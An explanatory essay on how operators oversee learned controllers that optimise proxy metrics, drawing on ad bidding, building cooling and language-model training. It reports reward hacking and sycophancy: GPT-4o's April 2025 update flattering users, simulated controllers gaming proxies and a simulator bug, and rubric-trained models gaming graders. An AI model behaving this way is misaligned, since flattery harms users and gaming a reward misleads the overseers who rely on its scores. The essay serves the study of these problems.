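# Oversight of learned controllers that optimise proxy metrics the operator cannot inspect

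## The operator, the controller, the proxy and the true outcome

A learned controller is a system that repeatedly chooses actions using a rule learned from data. Such systems set bids for online advertisements, adjust the cooling plants of large buildings and, in the case of language models, write replies to users. Some continue learning after deployment. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the controller's target, is responsible for its results and can change or stop it.

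The operator wants a true outcome, a result in the world such as extra sales, a comfortable building that uses less electricity, or advice that leaves a user better off. Such results usually come late, cost money to establish or can be measured only in part, and a controller that acts every few minutes cannot wait for them. It instead tries to raise or lower a proxy, a quantity that an instrument can measure or a model can predict soon after each action. Oversight is often difficult because the proxy and the true outcome sometimes move differently and the operator cannot fully see how they arose.

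### The loop

Operator and controller take part in a cycle with six steps.

1. The operator sets a target, such as a cost per sale or a set of weights on different marks of a good answer, and sometimes limits that the controller must respect.
2. The controller takes in readings of its surroundings and acts.
3. An instrument measures the proxy, or a model predicts it.
4. A learning procedure uses the proxy to revise the controller's rule.
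5. The true outcome arrives, perhaps months later and perhaps for only some of the actions.
6. The operator compares the outcome with the target and corrects the target, the proxy or the learned model. Any such correction is a recalibration.

Acting, measuring and learning can go round thousands of times before the operator sees a single true outcome.

Many of these controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Its policy is the rule that turns an observed situation into an action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The reward is the proxy expressed as a number. When no instrument can provide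 the reward, as with the quality of a written answer, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how a human judge would rate the result.

Facebook's Horizon platform, which Gauci and colleagues described in 2019, is a working example. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, still calls their paper the clearest public account of the system around such a controller. Among other things, Horizon decides whether to send a user a notification or drop it. After each decision, it logs business measures M₁, M₂ and so on. It computes the reward only at training time, as R = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + …. People choose the weights w, and the sum can include a penalty for every notification sent. Facebook retrains the policy daily on the data the policy has just produced.

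A controller that always takes the action it currently rates best produces no evidence about whether another would have done better. Exploration means deliberately taking actions that do not look best in order to learn from them, and somebody bears the resulting loss. Rawat reports the size of that loss for a bidding controller at Meta, from work published in 2023. Engineers added random noise with a standard deviation of 5 per cent to the bids on a fraction of the traffic for two weeks. Performance fell by about half a per cent, and the platform would have accepted little more noise. Meta then trained on the logged data offline and deployed only the improved settings, a couple of dozen numbers in an existing formula. In that system, learning happens before deployment, and the controller that bids with advertisers' money does not change itself from day to day.

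### Three cases

In automated advertising, the operator and the owner of the controller are different firms. The operator is an advertiser who wants customers to find its site through a search engine. The controller is Google's Smart Bidding, which sets a separate bid in every advertising auction, according to Google's *About Smart Bidding*. It uses the searcher's device, location, language and exact query, along with other signals that advertisers cannot use when they bid by hand. The advertiser chooses a goal, such as as many sales as possible at a given average cost, and sets up tracking to record conversions, which are purchases, bookings or other valuable actions that follow a click. The system predicts the chance or value of a conversion before it sets each bid, according to *Setting Smarter Search Bids*. The proxy is the attributed conversion, a sale that Google's accounting credits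 to an advertisement. The true outcome is the sales that the advertising caused, which excludes purchases by customers who would have bought anyway, though each of these can still count as a full conversion in the proxy.

The cooling case comes from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a maker of building-management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials on a university campus and in a mixed commercial building. One trial ran from July to November 2021. The operators were the facility managers and Trane. The controller chose twelve settings, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps in use, for the chiller plant, which cools the building's water. Its proxy was the plant's metered energy use. The true outcome was using less energy than the old hand-written rules would have, while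 keeping the building comfortable and the equipment unharmed.

The engineers handled comfort and safety through constraints rather than through that proxy. With Trane and the facility managers, they drew up 59 constraints on the actions and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. At each step the controller generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. For each one, ten neural networks predicted the average power use over the next 15 minutes and the reading of every constrained sensor. The controller rejected any combination whose predicted readings came too close to a limit, and it widened the safety margin where the networks disagreed. It then usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement. In the 5 per cent of steps when it explored, it favoured disagreement instead of penalising it. Luo and colleagues found the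 constraints hard to write because facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation but had never had to list them all in advance. Nothing in the design protected anything the managers forgot. Four years later, Rawat still found that field applications of reinforcement learning were rare outside games, robotics and language models, and that few were well documented, so this trial remains unusually informative.

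For language models, the main example is the April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI is the operator, the model is the controller, and each reply is an action. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like the answer. The proxy is the weighted combination of these signals. The true outcome is help that serves the user, including after the conversation has ended. In the April update, OpenAI added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's early assessment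 was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding this tendency in check, but it did not publish a test that separated the changes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### What the operator may be unable to inspect

An operator may not know how the proxy is computed, why the controller chose an action, or whether the proxy still tracks the true outcome. People often use the word "opaque" for all three. Each needs a different check, and passing one is little evidence that the system would pass the others.

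Google's *About attribution models* gives the example of a woman who clicks a restaurant's advertisements after four searches, starting with "restaurant tuscany" and ending with the restaurant's name, and then books a table. If the advertiser chooses last-click attribution, the final search gets all the credit for the booking. The default data-driven model splits the credit among the four searches, in shares that Google's software, not the advertiser, estimates from the account's past data. Automated bids follow the resulting figures, so the choice of model also changes later bids.

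The suitable check here is to test the measurement on a case with a known answer. Google recommends test conversions for finding faults in the tracking, and offers a report that compares the two attribution models. Luo and colleagues could check their thermometers in a similar way. When only one chiller runs, the sensor at its outlet and the sensor in the shared pipe should nearly agree, but at times they did not. In one instance the chiller's sensor read 2°F above the shared one. The controller had learned this difference from the data, and set the chiller to 47°F to bring the shared sensor to its limit of 45°F. Whether that was helpful or harmful depends on which sensor was right. If the shared sensor read low, the water was too warm even though the recorded temperature met the constraint.

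Checking why a controller chooses its settings requires inspecting its model, or at least testing how the model responds to changed inputs. The cooling engineers found that early versions of their prediction model made no use of the control settings. The old rules had kept most settings constant, so a model could achieve a low average error from weather and load alone, yet be useless for choosing settings. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote what they called unit tests. They took one recorded moment, changed one setting, held everything else fixed, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change that engineers expected. For example, running two chillers instead of one should use more energy at a load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. They averaged the results for a few dozen such relationships into one score, which became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy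 a new model. The engineers accepted a worse average error in exchange for a better score.

Advertisers cannot do this with Smart Bidding. The reports Google lists for them cover the most important signals, average targets and conversion delay, and simulators estimate the results a different target would have produced. All of these summarise many auctions and do not explain any individual bid. Google also provides the simulators and runs the controller.

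Neither kind of check would have been enough for OpenAI in April 2025. The company had chosen the reward signals and their weights itself and could query the model as much as it liked, but it lacked evidence that a higher score still meant better help. Its trial with a small group of users went well, but such trials measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same sort of data that had just gone into the reward. A test that uses the same measure as the proxy will tend to have the same errors. Although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, OpenAI released it because the trial users had responded well.

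To find out whether a proxy still tracks the true outcome, the operator has to measure that outcome independently of the proxy. In advertising, this means withholding advertisements from some people and comparing sales. Adgully's *Google Ads now uses data-driven attribution as the default* quotes Google as saying that it uses such holdback experiments to bring its attribution closer to the "true incremental value" of advertisements. This offers some reassurance, but the advertiser has to trust Google's calibration unless it runs its own experiment, which it can do without understanding the controller's bids. Such experiments provide the most important evidence for deciding whether to keep or stop a controller, because Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning once it becomes a target, applies to transparent proxies as well as hidden ones. Knowing how the proxy is computed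 and why the controller acted as it did becomes valuable when something has gone wrong and the operator must decide what to repair.

### Four time scales

How soon any of these checks can lead to a correction depends on four intervals. The control step is the time from one action to the next. The learning update is the time between revisions of the controller's rule. The outcome delay is the time from an action to the arrival of its measured result. The operator sets the fourth interval, the time between recalibrations.

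| | Advertising bids | Building cooling | GPT‑4o in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control step | One auction | 5 minutes | One reply |
| Learning update | Continuous | Daily | A new round of training for each release |
| Outcome delay | Days to weeks, depending on the product | Minutes for energy use; months for a fair comparison with the old rules | Two days for clear warning signs; unknown for lasting effects on users |
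| Interval between recalibrations | As often as the advertiser changes the target | No fixed interval; engineers revised constraints as conflicts appeared | Five major updates in about a year, plus the emergency reversal in April |

In advertising, the outcome delay is called the conversion cycle, the time between a click and the recorded sale. It is short for a food-delivery service and long for a car dealership. Many recent clicks therefore look like failures only because their sales have not yet been recorded. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* states that the system gives recent data less weight for advertisers with long cycles, to avoid cutting bids needlessly. Purchases made after the conversion window closes are never counted. Google's *About conversion windows* gives a default window of 30 days after a click, adjustable from 1 to 90 days depending on the source of the conversions.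 Shortening the window therefore changes the proxy, even if customers behave as before.

A single controller may also face several delays at once. In the cooling plant, a new flow rate took effect within about five minutes. A change in the number of running chillers had to stay in place for two hours, because the constraints ruled out frequent switching, and Luo and colleagues used a hand-written rule for that decision. The order in which the chillers took turns could change only every few weeks, and they did not let the controller set it. Data also accumulated slowly, at about 300 samples a day, while the facility managers expected the new system to match the old one within weeks.

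Developers of language models have since made the learning update much faster. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in language models, reports that it can train a coding model on live user interactions and release a new version in about five hours. For its smaller model, which suggests edits as a programmer types, it reports taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step. Its measures include whether an edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up, both of which are available quickly. It may take months, and hundreds of further updates, before it becomes clear whether the code was sound, and faster training does not shorten that wait.

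Operators can similarly change a controller's target before they have enough evidence to judge their previous change. Smart Bidding adjusts its bids as soon as an advertiser changes a target. Google lets advertisers change targets as often and by as much as they like, but advises them to wait one or two conversion cycles before judging the result. An advertiser with a three-week cycle who revises the target every Monday will have made two more changes before most of the sales from the first one are recorded.

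## How optimisation separates a proxy from the outcome

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about UK monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, dates from the 1990s. Neither version gives the size of the effect, which is what an operator most needs to know. A proxy that loses half its usefulness under optimisation may still be worth using, but one that starts to move opposite to the outcome can make the controller worse than having no controller.

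### Choosing the best of many

Suppose a controller must choose one of 1,000 options. Each has a true value v, but the controller can measure only a proxy u = v + e, where e is an error unrelated to v. Both v and e follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The controller picks the option with the highest u.

If a controller chooses among 1,000 options, each option's proxy score u might be the sum of its true value v and an independent error e, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24. The variances of v and e add, so u has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, and the highest u averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Since v and e vary equally, each contributes half of a high score on average. The option with the highest score therefore has an average true value of about 2.3, half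 its average proxy score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If v and e are independent and normal with mean zero, the expected true value of an option that scores u is

u × Var(v) / (Var(v) + Var(e)).

When the error has nine times the variance of the true value, the highest-scoring of 1,000 options has a proxy score of about 10.2 but a true value of about 1.0. Searching more options still raises the true value of the one selected. With equal variances, the highest-scoring of a million options has a true value of about 3.4, compared with 2.3 for the highest-scoring of a thousand.

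Economists call this shortfall the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply the term to language models that generate several replies and keep the one with the highest score. It also applies to an advertiser who tries 1,000 advertisements for a week and keeps the one with the most recorded sales. That advertisement will probably do worse afterwards, even if nobody has gamed the metric. An operator who knew the two variances could discount the score to correct for this.

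### Errors with heavy tails

The calculation depends on the normal distribution, which makes extreme errors very rare. A true value of 2.3 with an error of 2.3 is about 200 times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 4.6. High scores therefore usually come from options with both a high true value and a large positive error.

Other distributions give a different result. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1, and consider options that score at least 20. An ordinary option, with a true value near 0, needs an error of at least 20, which happens once in 8,000 draws. An excellent option, with a true value of 3, needs an error of at least 17, which happens once in about 4,900 draws. The excellent option is only about 1.6 times as likely to reach the score, but just one option in 740 has a true value of 3 or more. Nearly all the options that score at least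 20 are therefore ordinary ones with a large error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general form of this result. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose the error is independent of the true value and heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the required score rises, the expected true value of the options that pass then falls back to the average of all options, so selection gains nothing. If the tail of the error instead shrinks faster than every exponential, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound. The paper also shows that a penalty for leaving a known policy does not remove the danger of heavy tails.

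Capping the reward would remove the extreme errors but also hide real extremes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading program. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a capped reward would give the program no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings also found no extreme scores. This evidence is limited, since the models are small by current standards and no search can cover all possible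 text. If the finding holds, heavy tails do not explain why language models get worse under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails instead.

### Errors that depend on the true value

An error that averages zero and has thin tails can still do damage if it is larger for some kinds of option than for others. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is standard normal, but only options with true values between −1 and 1 have any error, which is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy therefore measures excellent options exactly but can score mediocre ones far above their true value. As the required score rises, mediocre options increasingly outnumber excellent ones among those that pass, and the average true value of this group ends up no higher than 1.

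For language models, the cause most often suspected is a feature that human judges reward but that does not make an answer better. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true acceptability of an answer, s is the spurious feature and α is a number between 0 and 1. The effect of optimisation then depends on how s varies among answers with the same q.

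An invented example shows how such a feature can produce a reversal. Suppose 89 per cent of a model's replies are ordinary, with a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 0. Another 10 per cent are good, with a score of 1 and a true value of 1. The remaining 1 per cent flatter the user, which raises the score to 2 but does harm, so their true value is −1. Across all replies, the correlation between score and true value is 0.61, which many operators would find reassuring. Suppose the system then generates n replies for each user and sends the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n selection.

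| Replies generated per user (n) | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 17 | 1.02 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 1.63 | −0.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

Picking the highest-scoring reply from a small batch mostly yields good replies, but a batch of hundreds nearly always contains some flattery, which scores highest. As the number of replies n increases, the true value of the selected reply peaks at n = 17 and then falls, while its proxy score keeps rising. Only n changes, since the model and the scoring rule stay the same throughout.

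### Is there a proxy that cannot be hacked?

An operator might hope to find a proxy for which this reversal is impossible. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when one exists. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π on the proxy, and J₂(π) for its expected return on the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

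J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The rewards are hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ improves the proxy and worsens the true result. They are unhackable if no such pair of policies exists. Ties don't count as hacking, so an unhackable proxy may ignore some differences that matter to the operator, as long as it never reverses one.

In one published example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that scores the attic and bedroom at 1 each and the kitchen at 0 is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. A proxy that scores only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite.

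Even the better proxy can rank robots wrongly if they are allowed to act at random. A robot that cleans the attic with probability one half and otherwise does nothing scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if a policy change that raises the proxy return can never lower the true return. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy the same way as the true reward or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. A useful proxy that simplifies the true reward is therefore hackable over this set.

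The proof is easiest to follow for policies that randomise only once, at the start. Suppose the two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best on both, and another is worst on both. A mixture of the two follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum. Any other policy π therefore ties with one mixture on the proxy and with one on the true reward. If these mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would beat π on one reward and lose to it on the other, which would contradict unhackability. Each policy therefore ties with the same mixture on both rewards, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues use a geometric argument to reach the same conclusion for policies that randomise at every step.

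The theorem still holds if we consider only good policies, because it applies to any set that contains a policy and every slight variation of it. Such sets include the set of all policies whose proxy return is within a fixed distance of the best, and the set of all policies that are almost deterministic.

The theorem does not cover finite sets of policies. For any finite set in which at least two policies behave differently, there is some proxy that is informative, unhackable, and simpler than the true reward or at least different from it. The robot with no coin to toss is one example. But the proxy an operator already uses may still be hackable. Infinite sets without the kind of region the theorem requires may or may not have an unhackable proxy of this kind. Meta's bidding system, which tunes a couple of dozen numbers in a fixed formula, probably has such a set, so the theorem does not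 show whether its proxy is hackable.

The theorem also does not show how likely or how large a reversal is. A pair of rewards counts as hackable even if training would never reach the two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders, or if the loss between those policies is trivial. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and call their definition arguably too strict. Their conclusion that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" therefore goes beyond what they proved.

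Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed a more practical definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the flattery example, the base policy sends a single reply, with a true value of 0.09. The true value starts to fall after 17 replies, but by this definition hacking begins only at 61, where selection becomes worse than sending the first reply. Operators can use this threshold because they can usually keep the old policy instead.

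### What happens as controllers become more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how often reversals occur in practice by building nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks. In the traffic task, a controller drives some of the cars on a road network. In the COVID task, it tightens or relaxes social distancing in a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose task, it sets an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The last task is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river. Some of the proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, others replaced a goal with a related quantity, and one measured the right quantity in only part of the road network.

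For each proxy, Pan and colleagues trained controllers of increasing capability and scored them on the true reward. They measured capability mainly by the size of the neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As checks, they also varied the length of training, the precision of the controller's actions and the quality of its observations.

| Task | Flawed proxies | Proxies for which true reward fell | Falls that were abrupt |
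|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic experiment, the true reward reflected average commuting time, but the proxy was average speed. Small networks learned to merge their cars from a slip road by slowing the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the cars they controlled on the slip road. Traffic on the main road no longer had to slow down, and since it greatly outnumbered the stopped cars, average speed rose. Average commuting time rose too, because the people on the slip road never finished their trips. The change came suddenly as the networks grew, and "The Effects of Reward Misspecification" calls such shifts phase transitions.

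The glucose controller failed more gradually. Larger networks gave more insulin, which reduced the patient's medical risk, the proxy. But they did worse on the true reward, which measured the patient's expected cost for insulin and emergency visits. A rich patient might prefer the safer treatment, so whether this is a failure depends on the patient. The case is still a fair model of an operator whose proxy leaves out a cost that someone else has to pay.

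In most of these experiments, the proxy and the true reward correlated positively across simulated runs even for controllers that were already exploiting the gap between them, so a positive correlation offered little protection. Among the four tasks, only the traffic experiment with average speed had a negative correlation.

The five failures in nine show that passing a test at one level of capability is weak evidence about the next. They do not estimate how often real proxies fail, because Pan and colleagues designed the flaws and the networks were small. One Riverraid proxy, which penalised jerky movement too little, did no harm as networks grew, but longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The other rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and some controllers scored well on it without playing by exploiting a simulator bug that held the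 plane still at the start of the level. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without seeing the true reward, with mixed success.

### The overoptimisation curve

Finding the turning point requires many measurements of the true outcome. With language models, that would mean paying people to judge a very large number of answers. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, avoided this expense by treating the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This "gold" model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels and serve as proxies. They optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

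They needed a measure of how far optimisation had gone, and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy π and the initial one π₀:

KL = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)),

where the sum runs over possible answers x. It is zero when the policies are identical, and grows as π favours answers that π₀ would rarely have given. With d = √KL, the gold score, measured from its starting level, followed these curves:

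- best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly it later bends down. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Beyond these peaks, the curves predict that further optimisation lowers the gold score. The best-of-n curve loses its entire gain by twice the peak distance.

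For best-of-n, the divergence is KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, which depends only on the number of answers, n. A thousand answers give d ≈ 2.4, and 60,000 give only d ≈ 3.2. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula with α and β after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers but before running the experiment with up to 60,000, which makes the good fit more convincing.

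The reinforcement-learning curve is harder to use as a warning because the position of its peak depends exponentially on α/β. The gold score peaks at d ≈ 7.4 if that ratio is 3, and at d ≈ 12.2 if it is 3.5. A modest error in estimating α and β early in training therefore produces a large error in the predicted stopping point.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at nearly the same divergence as the smaller model's. This result is tentative because the researchers tried only two sizes of language model.

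Gao and colleagues link the curves to different causes of Goodhart's law. They interpret the gap between α and the proxy score's steeper rise as the winner's curse from the selection example. They attribute β mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length long after extra length stops helping. Collecting fresh labels during training should therefore reduce the fall. If an operator retrains the reward model k times at equally spaced distances, and α and β stay constant, the formula predicts an improvement of βd log k. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

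The main limitation is that the experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the gold model that supplies its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. GPT‑4o's April 2025 update involved the second gap, because users gave a thumbs-up to replies that served them badly. A reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would have had the same problem.

### Later evidence

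Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. When GPT‑4 judged which answers won, the reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning curve. The evidence for a peak is therefore stronger than the evidence for either formula, and the predicted location of the peak depends on which formula the operator picks.

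Khalaf and colleagues proved that under best-of-n selection, and some mathematical assumptions, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so a peak is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains why selecting on an inaccurate proxy can be harmless. A proxy that overrates every option by the same amount still ranks them all correctly. Whether errors do harm depends on whether they favour the options that optimisation finds.

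The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that overoptimisation appears with reinforcement learning, direct training on comparisons and selection among finished answers. It argues that stronger optimisation systematically drives a policy towards whatever the evaluator fails to measure. The range of methods is good evidence that the problem is widespread but, given the theorem of Khalaf and colleagues, not that it is universal.

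More data postpones the peak only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score achievable with each proxy. That score grew roughly in line with √log M, which rises by only 40 per cent over this 500-fold increase in data.

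Aouad and colleagues explain this with the selection example. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the labels give no information about any others. A policy can therefore gain no more from the labels than the value of the best of those 2M answers, and the maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The same theory implies that the safe amount of divergence grows with log M, so an operator who doubles the training data should allow only slightly more optimisation. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost as well as one in √log M, so the exact form is uncertain, but both grow very slowly. Aouad and colleagues used neither human labels nor actual policy training, and they list both as next steps.

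Recent training runs show both a late peak and a decline from the earliest measurements. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers trained a model on medical questions and tested it on a separate, harder set. The reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks each answer against. The proxy and the gold score rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent. By step 600 the proxy had reached 72 per cent, but the gold score had fallen. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 percentage points from its peak.

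The legal model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) showed no such early improvement. Its accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50 per cent at step 15 of training, 44 per cent at step 30 and 33 per cent at step 45, while the proxy rose. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers also grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007, which is tiny compared with the distances in the gold-model experiments. Gao and colleagues had warned against using KL to compare different methods of optimisation, and the small value in this run would be a misleading guide to how much accuracy the model lost.

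An operator therefore cannot tell from a rising proxy whether the turning point has passed. In the medical run, the proxy rose both before and after step 240, so anyone watching it alone would have seen 600 steps of apparent progress. To tell the two phases apart, the operator has to measure the true outcome at more than one stage of optimisation. One measurement should be of the policy before optimisation began, because in a case like the legal model every later version may already be worse.

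## Instability while the controller is learning

Measurements are hardest to interpret soon after a controller starts or an operator changes it. During this learning period, results can swing widely even if nothing is wrong with the controller or its proxy. This is because the controller tries actions that may turn out badly in order to learn their effects, and it estimates those effects from few results while others have yet to arrive. An operator may mistake the swings for failure and stop a controller that would have worked, or mistake a real failure for learning and let it continue longer than necessary.

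The problem mainly affects controllers that learn in use, such as advertising bidders and the cooling controller. OpenAI trained GPT‑4o before each release, so users did not use a partly trained version.

### Three causes of early noise

Exploration is the easiest cause of lost performance to estimate in advance, because the developer sets how often it happens. If a controller explores in 5 per cent of its steps and does 20 per cent worse in those steps, it loses 1 per cent overall. Even if the exploratory steps achieved nothing, the loss would be 5 per cent, provided that a bad step does not worsen later ones, so a fall of 30 per cent would need another explanation.

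Swings are much larger when results are scarce. If sales occur independently at a steady average rate, and a period brings n sales on average, the count has a standard deviation of √n. About 95 per cent of counts then fall within a proportion 1.96/√n of the average. This margin is 62 per cent for ten sales, 28 per cent for 50 and 10 per cent for about 384.

These errors carry over into the controller's actions. A simple bidder with a target of $40 per sale should bid $2 a click if 5 per cent of clicks lead to a sale. A thousand clicks bring 50 sales on average, but the count could easily be anywhere from 36 to 64, so a bid based on that count could be anywhere from $1.44 to $2.56. The error grows if the bidder needs separate estimates for different devices, places or times of day, because 50 sales split evenly among five groups leave only ten in each.

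Bids that are too low also tend to last longer than bids that are too high, because they win fewer auctions and so are slower to produce the evidence that would correct them. A bidder that stops bidding for a group of customers entirely gets no such evidence. Exploration partly prevents this.

Delays between clicks and sales always make a new controller look worse than it is, whereas chance can make it look better or worse. Suppose every sale comes exactly seven days after its click, and the advertiser spends the same amount each day. After 14 days, the advertiser has paid for 14 days of clicks but has seen the sales from only seven, so the cost per sale since the change looks twice as high as it is. After 21 days it still looks 50 per cent too high. The advertiser can avoid this error by leaving out clicks less than seven days old, and the controller needs a similar correction.

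### How advertising platforms define the learning period

Google's *Duration of the learning period for campaigns and what affects it* lists three reasons for a "Learning" label on an automated campaign. The advertiser may have created or reactivated a bidding strategy, changed one of its settings, or changed its composition by adding or removing campaigns, ad groups or keywords. Calibrating to the new goal can then take up to about 50 conversions or three conversion cycles, though it can be quicker if the advertiser already has plenty of conversion data, including from earlier campaigns.

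These two limits can be far apart. For an advertiser with five conversions a day and a seven-day delay, 50 conversions take 10 days to occur and three cycles take 21. If the 50 conversions must come from clicks made after the change, the last of them arrives on about day 17. For an advertiser with one conversion a day and a two-day delay, three cycles take six days, but 50 conversions take seven weeks. Six conversions would leave a margin of error of 80 per cent. Google's rule does not specify which limit applies when they differ, so the longer one is safer.

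Neither limit marks the end of learning. Google states that its algorithms continue to learn after the label disappears, and an estimate based only on 50 conversions would still have a margin of error of 28 per cent. At five conversions a day, the margin would take 77 days to fall to 10 per cent, and by then the season or the competition may have changed.

Some changes also disturb performance without triggering the label. *About bid strategy learning in Search Ads 360*, Google's guide to its tool for managing large search campaigns, gives new conversion goals and small changes of target as examples. A new conversion goal changes what the controller counts as success, so the advertiser has good reason to wait even if no label appears. Google recommends waiting two to three conversion cycles before judging results in this tool, but suggests one or two for a new target in Smart Bidding. An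 advertiser who keeps a dated record of every change does not have to rely on the label.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has a similar rule. According to Meta's *Understanding and optimizing your ad campaign*, learning happens separately in each ad set, a group of advertisements with shared settings such as the audience. Learning stabilises with at least 50 events, such as purchases or app installs, over seven days, or slightly more than seven a day. An advertiser with five events a day would get about 35 a week and might never qualify.

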